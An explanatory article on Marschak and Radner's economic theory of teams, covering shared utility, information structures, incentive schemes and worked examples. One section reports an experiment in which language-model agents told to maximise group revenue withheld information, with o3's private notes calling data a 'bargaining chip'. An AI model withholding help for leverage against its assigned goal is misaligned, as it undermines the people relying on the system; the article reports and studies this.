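# Team theory for designing cooperative agents: shared utility, information structures, and what agents must predict and compute

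## What is a team in Marschak and Radner's sense?

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner define a team as a group of agents who have the same utility function and the same prior beliefs, control different actions, and may hold different information. A set of thermostats that one engineer programmes to keep a building comfortable could be a team by this definition, but a football side whose players also care about their own goal tallies is not quite one. Marschak and Radner developed team theory, a branch of decision theory, in the 1950s, at first at the Cowles Commission for Research in Economics in Chicago, and set it out at length in their book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972).

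Team theory began as an attempt to work out who in an organisation should know what, who should decide what, and how each person should act on what they know. Radner (1989) observed in *Dynamic Games in Organization Theory* that in all but the smallest organisations, no one person has all the relevant information or directly controls all the activities. In a dictionary entry on teams, Radner (2018) divides the work into allocating decisions and information among the members and then finding the best rules for a given allocation.

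The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (1982), pointed out that decentralisation only makes sense if sending information is costly, since otherwise everyone could report to one office, which could compute the best plan. He thought the large economic literature on decentralised planning avoided this difficulty. The usual procedures reduced the number of messages but were still designed to reach the fully optimal plan, which is reasonable only if messages cost next to nothing. Marschak introduced teams to account for the cost of communication indirectly. The analyst fixes how much the members can communicate and through which channels, then works out how well they can do within those limits. Repeating this with different channels gives the value of the change, which the organisation can then compare with its cost.

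### The formal problem

Let x be the state of the world, meaning everything relevant to the payoff that the agents do not control. All the agents start from one probability distribution over x, the common prior. Agent i does not see x itself. It sees

yᵢ = ηᵢ(x),

where the function ηᵢ may leave out nearly everything, or may return a noisy reading (the noise is then one more component of x). The functions η₁, ..., ηₙ together make up the information structure, which specifies what each agent knows when it acts, including any messages it has received. Agent i then takes an action aᵢ. Its decision rule αᵢ is a function that gives an action for each thing it may know, so that aᵢ = αᵢ(yᵢ). Finally, the team payoff ω(x, a₁, ..., aₙ) is a single number that depends on the state of the world and on everyone's actions. The team problem is to choose all the rules α₁, ..., αₙ together so as to maximise

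E[ω(x, α₁(η₁(x)), ..., αₙ(ηₙ(x)))],

where the expectation averages over x with the weights of the common prior.

Nearly all the difficulty arises because αᵢ can depend only on yᵢ. Without that restriction, the team could choose the best list of actions for each x separately. Arrow calls the restriction informational feasibility, meaning that a decision cannot depend on more than the decision maker knows. Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming*, write it as an equation requiring each agent's decision to equal its own expected value given what that agent can observe. This gives limits on information the same mathematical form as other constraints on an optimisation, such as limits on budgets or materials.

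Arrow's own example is small enough to solve. Several managers each hold a stock of a different resource, and one unit of a joint product takes one unit of every resource. A manager can also put resources to a side use, worth wᵢ per unit. The stocks vary independently, and each manager sees only his or her own. With two managers, x is the pair of stocks (x₁, x₂), the observation yᵢ is just xᵢ, the action aᵢ is the amount delivered to joint production, and the payoff is

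min(a₁, a₂) + w₁(x₁ − a₁) + w₂(x₂ − a₂).

If both managers knew both stocks, and w₁ + w₂ were less than 1, each would deliver an amount equal to the smaller stock. Neither can follow that instruction without knowing what the other has. Arrow proved that the best rules instead take the form "deliver everything up to a ceiling c, and put the rest to the side use", with the same c for all managers. To find c, consider raising it slightly. The team gets more of the joint product only when every stock exceeds c, but it gives up side use wᵢ whenever stock i exceeds c. At the best ceiling the two effects balance:

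P(x₁ > c) · P(x₂ > c) = w₁ · P(x₁ > c) + w₂ · P(x₂ > c).

Suppose each stock is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side use is worth 1/4 per unit. The equation becomes (1 − c)² = (1 − c)/2, which gives a ceiling of 1/2. The expected payoff is then 17/48, or about 0.354. Delivering everything would earn 0.333 on average and delivering nothing 0.250. If both managers could see both stocks, they would earn 0.417. A telephone line between them is therefore worth having only if it costs less than about 0.06 units of product each time they face the problem.

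The managers in this example choose their rules before either of them has looked in the warehouse. Suppose the first manager looks and finds 0.8. The best amount for her to deliver depends on what the second manager will deliver, which depends on what he has found, and she cannot see that. She can know how much he would deliver for each stock he might have found, but only if he has a rule and she knows it. The expected payoff from her delivering 0.5 therefore has no definite value until his whole rule is in place, including the parts for stocks he does not have today. He is in the same position with respect to her. So the team has to pick the rules jointly and in advance, and each manager then applies the chosen rule to the stock they observe.

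### Between one decision maker and a game

If all the functions ηᵢ gave the same information, the team would amount to a single decision maker, who could compute the best list of actions, one per agent, for each thing the agents might jointly know. Team problems fall outside ordinary decision theory because the agents have different information.

In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) describes a team as a set of decision makers, a probability distribution over states, a set of strategies for each member and one payoff function shared by all. If each member has a separate payoff function, the result is a game. Groves asked how the head of a firm could pay self-interested managers so that they would behave as a team. Members of an actual team don't need such incentives because their interests don't conflict.

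Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, note that a team can also be treated as a game in which all players have identical payoffs, or as one individual with imperfect recall, who must make several decisions and cannot remember at one of them what she knew at another. They prefer the second interpretation, which fits the position of a designer, who writes all the rules but cannot be present when the agents apply them.

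Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, asked the reader to imagine this designer as a systems engineer who wants to automate a number of production units completely, using a set of computers and some communication channels of limited capacity. The engineer cannot get all the relevant information to every machine, so she settles for a limited information structure and programmes each machine to respond to its inputs in the way that is best for the whole. The "managers" in their model are these computers. The example was meant to help explain a paper about economic planning, but taken literally it describes the design of cooperative artificial agents rather well.

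### What the formulation assumes

Some of the assumptions are in the formula and some are in the way Marschak and Radner intended people to use it.

1. Every agent has the same utility function. Each cares about the team payoff and has no separate preference about who does the work or who gets the credit. Groves and Radner stated outright that they were leaving aside what would induce managers to follow the rules or to report accurately.
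2. Every agent starts from the same prior. Two agents can still disagree about x after they have made their observations, but only because they have observed different things.
3. Every agent knows the information structure. Agent 1 does not know what agent 2 saw this morning, but does know what kind of thing agent 2 sees, how reliable the reading is, and which messages pass between whom.
4. The agents have agreed on the rules, and each knows the rules of the others. If several sets of rules are equally good, the agents have settled on one of them.
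5. Carrying out the rules costs nothing and never goes wrong. Nobody pays for working out αᵢ(yᵢ), and nobody presses the wrong button.

The fifth assumption does not suit a systems engineer well. Groves and Radner restricted the information structure because computers and channels have limited capacity, yet they calculated only the best expected output that each structure permits, and did not compare actual ways of processing the information. They acknowledged this, and called an analysis that did compare them "more ambitious, and ultimately more satisfactory". The first four assumptions are easier to accept when one designer writes all the agents and can give them the same objective, the same prior and copies of each other's rules. They are much less plausible for a human organisation, or for machines built by different people.

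### Terms for solutions and for kinds of team

A set of decision rules is team-optimal when no other set gives a higher expected team payoff. It is person-by-person optimal when no single agent can raise the expected team payoff by changing its own rule alone. Team-optimal rules are always person-by-person optimal, but the converse can fail. In the example above, if both managers deliver nothing, neither can raise the payoff alone, because one resource without the other produces nothing. The pair then earns 0.250 when it could earn 0.354. Van Schuppen (2015), in *What Is Team Theory?*, describes the field's main problem as finding when person-by-person optimal rules are also team-optimal, and computing them.

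A team is static when no agent's action affects what another agent observes, and dynamic otherwise. The formula above describes a static team because each ηᵢ depends only on x. Agents in a static team can act at different dates, as they do in the model of Evstigneev and colleagues, where no decision alters what anyone can observe later.

A team whose agents send messages can be static or dynamic. If an agent always transmits the same kind of fact, the analyst can write the message into the information structure. Groves and Radner do this with a manager who announces the available supply of a resource, so each recipient's ηᵢ returns both the supply and what the recipient observes directly. In Groves's model, a strategy instead consists of rules for observing, sending messages and deciding. The team is dynamic once an agent chooses what to send and that choice changes what the recipient learns.

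### Where the theory came from

Marschak was born in Kiev in 1898, worked in Germany, Britain and then the United States, and directed the Cowles Commission from 1943 to 1948. In the memoir *Jacob Marschak*, Arrow (1991), a former member of his staff, sees the first sign of Marschak's interest in organisations in a 1923 paper on whether a socialist economy could plan rationally, which argued that socialists could use markets too. After 1948 Marschak turned to the value of information, and then to how the limits of communication shape an organisation.

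In the founding paper, *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), Marschak drew on the economic theory of the firm, statistical decision theory, game theory and the then new theory of communication. He credited the Office of Naval Research, particularly its Logistics Branch, with encouraging this kind of work. He presented the team as a particularly simple form of organisation and a first step in a big task.

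Radner joined Cowles as a research assistant in 1951 and took his doctorate in mathematical statistics in 1956, with a thesis on team decision functions. He and Marschak had already circulated a discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955), and Radner published a paper under the same title in 1962. The 1962 paper contains the best-known theorem of the early theory. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, the theorem shows that when all the random quantities are Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, some optimal set of rules is linear in the observations. A draft of the book's second chapter, *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (Marschak and Radner, 1958), was written fourteen years before the book was published.

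By then control engineers had taken up the subject. A power grid or a fleet of vehicles may have many controllers, each reading its own instruments. Hans Witsenhausen in 1971 and Yu-Chi Ho and K. C. Chu in 1972 studied how the information structure affects what such controllers can do. Progress was slow for a long time, which Evstigneev and colleagues attribute to conceptual and technical difficulties, but they see substantial advances over the last two decades. Researchers in multi-agent AI work mostly with a version that runs over many time steps, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent sees only part of a changing state, and its decision rule, now called a policy, specifies an action at every step based on what the agent has seen so far. Marschak and Radner's one-shot team problem is the static simplification of such decentralised decision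 problems.

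## What does giving every agent the same utility settle, and what does it leave open?

Agents that share a utility need no separate incentives to follow a team-optimal set of rules. If the others follow theirs, an agent cannot gain by sending a false report, withholding an observation or putting in less effort than its rule requires, because its expected utility is the expected team payoff, which the rules already maximize. Effort and messages may still lower utility, but the team payoff already includes that loss.

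The argument covers only agents whose colleagues follow good rules. A navigator who knows that the helmsman always steers ten degrees too far left has a reason to give him a false heading. She would do it for the good of the ship, though, and both would prefer to correct his steering.

Economists also use the word "team" for groups whose members have conflicting incentives. Foss and Lindenberg (2011), in *Teams, Team Motivation, and the Theory of the Firm*, contrast Marschak and Radner's book with a paper that Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz published in the same year. That paper is about people who produce something jointly. Because it is hard to measure what each person contributed, each may leave the effort to the others. Most later work on the theory of the firm dealt with conflicts of interest.

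### Two stable agreements

Agents who agree about the goal may still fail to agree about what to do. In the table below, each of two agents chooses A or B without seeing the other's choice. Each cell holds a single number because both agents receive the same payoff.

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 0 | 6 |

(A, A) is team-optimal. (B, B) is only person-by-person optimal, since an agent that switches to A alone lowers the shared utility from 6 to 0. If an agent thinks the other will choose A with probability p, its expected utility is 10p from A and 6(1 − p) from B, so it should choose A only if p is above 3/8. The table does not specify p.

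Game theorists call this the Hi-Lo game. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that virtually everyone who plays it in experiments picks the better option, and that standard game theory cannot explain why. Each agent should choose A if it expects the other to, but this gives neither a reason to expect it. An agent who knows nothing about the other can't solve the problem by giving each of the other's choices a probability of one half. That would make A worth 5 and B worth 3, but the other agent can reason the same way and would then choose A for certain, which contradicts the one half. Making the agents care more about each other doesn't help either, because any weighted average of two identical payoffs is the same payoff.

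A conversation would normally solve the problem, because an agent that intended to choose B would want the other to choose B too and so would have no reason to announce A. The systems engineer in Groves and Radner's example could skip the conversation and programme both machines to choose A. Coordination can fail when agents must work out their actions separately or learn them by trial and error. If both mostly choose B at first, each finds that B gives a higher payoff. Some payoff functions have no inferior outcome in which agents can get stuck this way. If both matches had a payoff of 10, the agents would instead need a convention for choosing between them.

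### Asking "what should we do?"

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden separately developed an answer called team reasoning. *Theories of Team Agency*, by Gold and Sugden, traces versions of the idea back to the 1960s. A team reasoner asks what "we" should do, finds the best combination of actions for the group, and does her part of it, whereas an ordinary player asks what she should do given what she expects the other player to do. In the table, the team reasoner compares the four cells, finds that (A, A) is best, and chooses A without first predicting the other player's choice.

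She does need to think of the two of them as a unit. The theory, as Gold sets it out in *Team Reasoning*, also requires common knowledge that both players think this way and can see which combination is best. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.) Bacharach thought that people slip into this frame of mind without choosing it, when prompted by something in the situation, such as an outcome that is better for everybody. Someone in that frame of mind does her part even if some of the group don't. For Sugden it is a choice, which a person makes only with some assurance that the others have made it too.

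Sugden's condition brings back part of the original difficulty. Suppose the other agent is a team reasoner with probability q and otherwise chooses B. Then A is the better choice only if q is above 3/8, the same threshold as before.

Team reasoning faces other objections. *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* points out that treating the two players as one agent means analyzing a different game. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, a report on experiments, objects that players must replace their own payoffs with collective ones, which abandons the principle that individuals choose what is best by their own preferences. This objection has less force for a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, because its members' own payoffs are already the collective ones and team reasoning changes only who does the choosing.

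Philosophers also dispute whether it is rational to think as a group. Neither Bacharach nor Sugden claimed that a person could choose to do so as a means to her ends. Gold explains that on their view goals always belong to some agent, so asking which serves the goal better can't settle whether the agent should be "me" or "us". Susan Hurley proposed that a person should pick whichever unit best realises her goals, but Gold doubts that the individual's goals deserve this priority. In a team the doubt hardly matters, because the individual and the group rank outcomes in the same order. For people in general, Gold and Colman call the problems with such arguments "probably insuperable".

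### The same payoff with different beliefs

Suppose now that (A, A) has utility 10 in good weather and 2 in bad weather, while (B, B) still has utility 6 and a mismatch still has utility 0. (A, A) is the better agreement if the chance of good weather is above 50%. Agent 1 puts the chance at 90% and Agent 2 puts it at 25%. They have the same evidence but started from different priors. Agent 1 therefore expects a utility of 9.2 from (A, A) and Agent 2 expects 4, so Agent 1 prefers (A, A) and Agent 2 prefers (B, B), even though they have the same utility function.

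When the agents' priors differ, the shared utility no longer settles much of what it did before. Whichever agent can commit first gets the outcome it prefers, because the other does better to match its choice than to mismatch. With a common prior, it would make no difference who went first. Lying can again benefit an agent, too. If only Agent 1 sees the weather forecast and Agent 2 believes what Agent 1 reports, Agent 1 may have a reason to report a better forecast than the one it saw.

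Başar (1985), in *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models*, gives a general treatment of two decision makers with quadratic costs. He shows that if their probability models differ, their expected costs differ too, and the team problem becomes a game. He studies a process in which each decision maker in turn announces the best reply to the other's latest rule, judged by his own probabilities and without needing to know the other's beliefs. The process converges to the team-optimal rules from any starting point if they share a probability model and the team cost is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but it may never converge if their models differ.

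Başar found that for a fairly wide class of problems with Gaussian (bell-curve) uncertainty, the process still settles when the two models are close enough, though at a slightly different pair of rules. In his simplest example, with one number for each observation and each action, it settles however much the decision makers disagree about the correlation between their observations, as long as they agree on everything else. The order of moves matters more, because if one of them leads and they disagree about how variable the observations are, the leader's best rule is generally not linear, as it would be under Radner's theorem for Gaussian teams.

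### Paying people to act as a team

People in a firm rarely start out with the same utility function, so somebody has to supply it. Groves looked at ways to do this through pay. The head of the firm could pay only the managers who make the correct decision, but would then have to know every correct decision already. Profit sharing requires less knowledge. Each manager gets a fixed salary plus a fraction of the firm's payoff, and so wants that payoff to be as high as possible. But Groves notes that profit sharing doesn't distinguish good managers from bad ones, because they all share the loss from one manager's mistake.

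Groves's alternative applies to a conglomerate in which each division's profit depends only on its own manager's decision and the head's. A manager who cares only about her own division may gain by sending the head false information. Groves lets her keep her division's profit and adds a payment equal to what the head expects the rest of the firm to earn, based on the messages received, minus a fixed charge. Her total is then the firm's expected payoff minus a constant, so she does best by maximizing that payoff.

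Suppose a firm has one crane, which would earn 5 at its docks and 7 at its quarry. The head sends the crane to whichever division reports the higher figure, and pays each manager what the other division should earn according to its report. If both managers are honest, the crane goes to the quarry and the docks manager is paid 7. If she claims that the crane would earn 8 at the docks, she gets it and earns 5, but her payment drops to zero. The lie costs her 2, the same amount it costs the firm. Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, gives a simple version of Groves's result, in which an honest report is best for each manager whatever the others report.

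Groves's theorem assumes that what one manager observes carries no information about the other divisions, and that each manager has a single best strategy when everyone else follows the team-optimal ones. The schemes make team-optimal behaviour an equilibrium but don't exclude other equilibria. If the two agents in the A/B table were managers who each received a tenth of the payoff, each would get 1, 0.6 or 0, and they could still get stuck at B.

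In the crane example the firm earns 7, but the managers receive 14 between them. Fixed charges can recover some of this. Groves saw no need for the payments to add up to any particular total, because they could be mere "success indicators" that nobody pays out in cash.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) considers teams whose members' payments must add up to the team's output, as in a partnership that divides its whole output among the partners. Maskin illustrates the problem with two partners who can each work, at a personal cost of 3, or shirk. Their output is either 12 or 0. The chance of 12 is 2/3 if both work, 1/3 if only one does, and zero if neither does. It is best for both to work, since they then produce 8 on average at a total cost of 6, a surplus of 2. If only one works, the average surplus is 1.

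But a partner who works raises the chance of high output by only 1/3, so working is worth at least 3 to her only if she receives at least 9 more when output is high than when it is low. Her colleague needs the same, which makes 18 in total. High output exceeds low output by only 12, so no way of dividing it will make both of them work.

An outsider can fill the gap. If she adds 2 when output is high and takes 4 when it is low, the partners share 14 when output is high and owe 4 when it is low, a difference of 18. She breaks even on average as long as both partners work. Holmström thought a firm's owner could play this role, and suggested that it gives firms whose owners are at least partly separate from the workers an advantage over partnerships.

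When output depends smoothly on effort and chance plays no part, each partner will put in the right amount of effort only if she receives the whole of any extra output she produces. The partners' shares of an extra unit can only add up to one, so no sharing rule can do this for all of them. In *Moral hazard in teams*, Border calls this argument a "fake proof" because a sharing rule might jump instead of changing smoothly, and then gives a better proof. There are exceptions when output also depends on chance. Maskin shows that both partners in his example can be induced to work if there is a third possible output level, because the level then gives some information about who shirked and the partners can divide the output accordingly.

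### One reward for every machine

A designer of artificial agents can avoid Holmström's problem altogether. Because a reward signal is a number in a program, she can give each of a hundred agents the whole team payoff without paying it out a hundred times. The agents also have no private disutility of effort unless she programs it in.

This shortcut creates a different difficulty if the agents have to learn their rules. A learning agent tries actions and favors those followed by higher rewards. When all agents receive one common reward, an agent can't easily tell whether the reward rose because of its own action or someone else's. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it gets worse as the team grows. Suppose each agent's action adds either 0 or 1 to the team payoff, and all the agents are still choosing at random. An agent needs about four trials with one colleague, or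 about 400 with a hundred colleagues, before the effect of its own action is twice the standard error of its estimate.

A common remedy is to subtract from each agent's reward an estimate of what the team would have earned if that agent had taken a default action. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the agent's actual choice, so the agent still prefers the same actions, but the subtraction removes much of the noise caused by its colleagues. Groves's scheme allows the same kind of adjustment, since a charge that doesn't depend on a manager's own report gives her no reason to change the report.

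*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) mentions credit assignment as one reason learning agents often fail to communicate over noisy or costly channels. In the paper's own experiment, messages were free. The agents were language models that received written instructions on what to maximise, instead of learning from a team reward.

### Language models working for a group

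Ten copies of the same model worked for 20 rounds in an imaginary company. Each agent started with some of the company's 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks to do, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory listed who held what. On its turn an agent could ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as often as it liked and at no cost, and it kept a copy of anything it sent. Every agent was prompted to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate. Each finished task brought in $10,000, which the system credited to the agent that submitted it, and a board showed each agent's earnings. Sending a piece to another agent therefore helped the group but left the sender's own earnings unchanged.

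Judging by the instruction, the team had an easy problem. The agents only had to ask for everything they needed, send whatever others asked for and submit tasks as soon as they could. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks on average. Yadav and colleagues ran eight 2025 models five times each, and the models' averages ranged from 12 to 161 tasks.

They then automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. In one condition, the system made all the useful requests, so a willing agent only had to answer them and submit its work. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agent only had to ask and submit. The table gives the output in each condition as a percentage of the simple program's, and then the change in output from three attempted remedies.

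| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit protocol | Bonus for sharing | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +74% | +49% |
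| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +64% | +20% | +114% |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. It did nearly as well as the simple program when the system answered its requests, but very badly when it had to answer other agents' requests. Yadav and colleagues also searched the private notes that the models wrote each round. Phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first appeared in 39% of o3's notes, and in none of the notes by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though the agents had nothing to bargain for.

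They put o3-mini in the same group, but the evidence for it is much weaker. At baseline it answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when the system took over making requests, though this help shouldn't make an agent less willing to answer. The share of its own completable tasks that it submitted also fell, from 95% to 61%. Failing to submit its own work doesn't withhold anything from its colleagues, so perhaps the larger number of incoming requests overwhelmed it.

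The results show no clear relationship between capability and cooperation, although the paper's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less. Across the eight models, output had a correlation of 0.16 with rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With so few models, that is indistinguishable from zero. All eight have since had successors, which may behave differently.

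One remedy paid agents $1,000 for each piece of information they sent, which gave even a selfish agent a reason to share. It nearly tripled o3's output, to 100 tasks. An agent that had adopted the group's revenue as its utility would have had a reason to share without the bonus. Another remedy hid the revenue board, the public system messages and the agents' earlier private notes, in case comparisons were making the agents competitive. GPT-4.1-mini's output roughly doubled, but only from 12 tasks to 25. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to do worse, though its results varied too much from run to run to be sure.

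The remaining remedy was a protocol of three short instructions: request what you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. It gave the agents decision rules as well as a goal, as the designer in team theory would. Yadav and colleagues expected it mainly to help models that were willing but unable, yet it helped GPT-5-mini, which they had classed as unwilling, more than the bonus did. Some of what looked like unwillingness may have been a failure to work out what the shared goal required. Even with the protocol, the best result was DeepSeek-R1's 166 tasks, well short of 204.

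## How does the information structure limit what a team can achieve?

The value of an information structure is the highest expected payoff that a team can attain under it:

V(η) = max E[ω(x, α₁(η₁(x)), ..., αₙ(ηₙ(x)))],

where the maximum is over all sets of decision rules. Observing and communicating usually cost something. If C(η) is that cost, the net value of the structure is V(η) − C(η), and a designer who is free to choose the structure should choose the one with the highest net value. The value of a single message is the amount by which adding it raises V. By the same reckoning, the telephone line between Arrow's two managers is worth about 0.06.

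Marschak (1968), in *Economics of Inquiring, Communicating, Deciding*, drew the same distinction between gross and net value for one person who buys information. Calculating net value by subtracting the cost of information from the benefit of better decisions assumes that the two are additive. He noted that statisticians and engineers routinely make this assumption, while economists object to it, at least when discussing theory.

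### Why more information cannot hurt a team

Groves and Radner describe an agent's information by the states that the agent cannot tell apart. For example, a manager who sees only her own stock cannot tell apart two states that differ only in the other stock. One information structure is finer than another if it lets every agent make all the distinctions it could make under the other, and perhaps more. A finer structure never has a lower value, because agents can ignore the new distinctions and follow the rules that were best under the old structure. The net value can still fall, because the team pays for the new information even if agents ignore it.

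In many pairs of information structures, neither is finer than the other, and which is better may then depend on the payoff. Marschak imagined a traveller who must decide on Thursday whether to fly on Saturday and can consult one of two barometers. The first is right 80% of the time, whether the weather will be good or dangerous. The second is always right before good weather but only half the time before dangerous weather. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 10% chance of dangerous weather and flies only if the barometer indicates good weather. With the first barometer, he flies into danger 2% of the time and stays at home 26% of the time. With the second, both figures are 5%. Marschak calculated that the first barometer is better if missing the appointment is less than one-seventh as bad as dying.

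In a game, an agent can lose by knowing more, because the other players know that it knows more and respond. Suppose a good used car is worth 8 to its owner and 10 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing to either, and both kinds are equally common. If neither person can tell which kind this car is, it is worth 4 on average to the owner and 5 to the buyer, so they can trade at 4.5 and each expect to gain 0.5. Now suppose the owner finds out which kind it is, and the buyer knows that he has. The owner will sell a good car only for 8 or more. He would sell a bad one at that price too, so the buyer would be paying at least 8 for a car worth 5 on average. At any lower price, only bad cars are for sale. Good cars are therefore no longer sold, and each person loses the expected gain of 0.5.

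The owner would like to promise to ignore what he has learned, but the buyer has no reason to believe him. If the two were a team whose payoff was the car's value to whoever ended up with it, the owner would hand over the car in either case, and his knowledge would do no harm.

### A worked example with two orders

Marschak and Radner's book illustrated the value of information with a shipyard that has two docks and sells in two markets. A smaller version is easy to solve by hand. Two agents each receive one order, priced independently at 40 or 24 with equal chance. Each agent accepts or refuses its order without seeing what the other does. Filling one order costs the yard 20, and filling a second costs another 45 because it must go to a less efficient dock. The payoff is the total price of the accepted orders minus the cost of filling them. The yard should never fill both, since even the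 higher price does not cover the 45 for the second order, but the agents may not know enough to avoid it.

If the agents observe nothing, they can only decide in advance who accepts an order. An order brings in 32 on average, so one acceptance earns 32 − 20 = 12 and two earn 64 − 65 = −1. The best plan is for exactly one agent to accept, which gives this structure a value of 12.

If each agent sees its own price, it has four possible rules. The table gives the expected payoff for every pair.

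| | Agent 2 always accepts | Only at 40 | Only at 24 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 always accepts | −1 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Only at 40 | 9.5 | 13.75 | 5.75 | 10 |
| Only at 24 | 1.5 | 5.75 | −2.25 | 2 |
| Never | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The best pair of rules is for both agents to accept only at 40. A quarter of the time both prices are 40 and the yard earns 80 − 65 = 15. Half the time only one price is 40 and the yard earns 20. The remaining quarter of the time it earns nothing, so the average is 13.75. The old arrangement, in which one agent always accepts and the other never does, is still person-by-person optimal, so agents who adjusted their rules one at a time could stay with it and gain nothing from seeing their prices.

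If agent 1 also tells agent 2 its price, the yard can fill one order every time. Agent 1 accepts at 40 and refuses at 24, and agent 2 accepts exactly when agent 1's price is 24. The yard earns 20 whenever at least one price is 40, and 4 when both are 24, so the average is (20 + 20 + 20 + 4)/4 = 16. Someone who knew both prices and made both decisions could do no better. A second message telling agent 1 the price agent 2 sees would therefore add nothing to the average, and the agents could keep the same rules.

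Agent 2's rule does not use agent 2's price. If agent 1's price is 40, filling agent 1's order is the best the yard can do, and if it is 24, agent 2's order is at least as good, so the team does not need to observe agent 2's price. The next table shows the value of each structure, and its net value if each observation costs 0.5 and each message costs 1.

| What the agents observe and send | Agent 1 accepts | Agent 2 accepts | Value | Net value |
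|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | Never | 12 | 12 |
| Own prices | At 40 | At 40 | 13.75 | 12.75 |
| Own prices; agent 1 tells agent 2 | At 40 | If agent 1's price is 24 | 16 | 14 |
| Own prices; each tells the other | At 40 | If agent 1's price is 24 | 16 | 13 |
| Agent 1's price only; agent 1 tells agent 2 | At 40 | If agent 1's price is 24 | 16 | 14.5 |

A message has no fixed value that a designer could look up before deciding on the rest of the structure. Agent 2's message is worth 2.25 if it is the only one, and nothing if agent 1 already sends one. Observations behave differently. If only one agent sees its price and cannot pass it on, the value stays at 12, so either observation is worthless alone, but the two together are worth 1.75. (Agent 2 could also learn what it needs by watching whether agent 1 accepts, but then the team would be dynamic.)

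In *Organization Structure*, the economist Thomas Marschak (2006) cites two opposite predictions about cheaper information technology. A 1958 prediction was that top managers would take over the decisions, and a more recent one is that unit managers would gain authority. Both can happen in the two-order example. When messages become cheap, agent 1's price should determine both decisions. When observations become cheap and messages stay expensive, each agent should look at its own price and decide for itself. With these payoffs, one observation and a message give a higher net payoff than two observations if the message costs less than 2.25 more than an observation.

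### How the actions interact

The value of the message also depends on what happens when both agents accept. Suppose the first order still costs 20 but the cost of the second varies.

| Cost of the second order | No observation | Own prices | Agent 1 also tells agent 2 | Value of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 30 | 14 | 17.5 | 18.5 | 1 |
| 45 | 12 | 13.75 | 16 | 2.25 |
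| 60 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 4 |

When the second order costs 20, the orders do not interact. Each is profitable whatever happens to the other, so neither agent needs to know the other's price. As the second order becomes more expensive, an agent needs to know more about what its colleague is doing. At 60, accepting both orders is so expensive that agents who cannot communicate should ignore their own prices. The message answers one yes-or-no question in every row of the table, so a designer cannot decide whether to pay for it by counting bits, the standard measure in communication engineering.

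Correlation between the prices also matters. In Detwarasiti and Shachter's version of the shipyard story, building a ship only for the West market earns 11 if the West price is high and 9 if it is low. Building one only for the East market earns 19 if the East price is high and 1 if it is low. Building both ships earns less than building only the more profitable one, unless a supervisor has moved equipment to the old dock beforehand. The West price is high with probability 25%. The East price is high with probability 90% when the West price is high, and 10% when the West price is low.

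Under the best rules, the supervisor leaves the equipment where it is, the East manager accepts only the high price, and the West manager refuses the high price and accepts the low one. A high price in the West means that her colleague probably has a better order, so she should leave the dock free for it. The team earns 11.3 on average with these rules. If the managers could compare prices before deciding, they would earn about 0.7 more.

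### Partial reports, prices and demands

A message may leave out much of what the sender knows. Arrow considered having each manager send a signal about the stock to a central office, which would calculate the best ceiling on deliveries and send it back. Suppose, with the numbers from before, that each manager reports only whether the stock is above or below 1/2. The best ceiling is 3/4 if both report above, 1/3 if one does, and 1/4 if neither does. The expected payoff rises from 0.354 to 0.380, which is about 42% of the gain from a full exchange. Arrow called the choice of signals an important but difficult problem, because more informative signals will presumably cost more.

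Economists had long been interested in one kind of partial report, the quantity of a resource that an enterprise would want at a given price. In the procedure that Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner discussed for socialist economies, a central office announces a price for a scarce resource, enterprises reply with the quantities they would want, and the office adjusts the price until demand equals supply. Groves and Radner asked how good the decisions could be if this procedure stopped after a single exchange.

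In their simplest model, a resource manager divides a supply among n enterprises. Enterprise i receives Kᵢ, and its own manager also makes a local decision Lᵢ, such as which production technique to use. Its output is

2μᵢKᵢ + 2λᵢLᵢ − Kᵢ² − Lᵢ² − 2qKᵢLᵢ.

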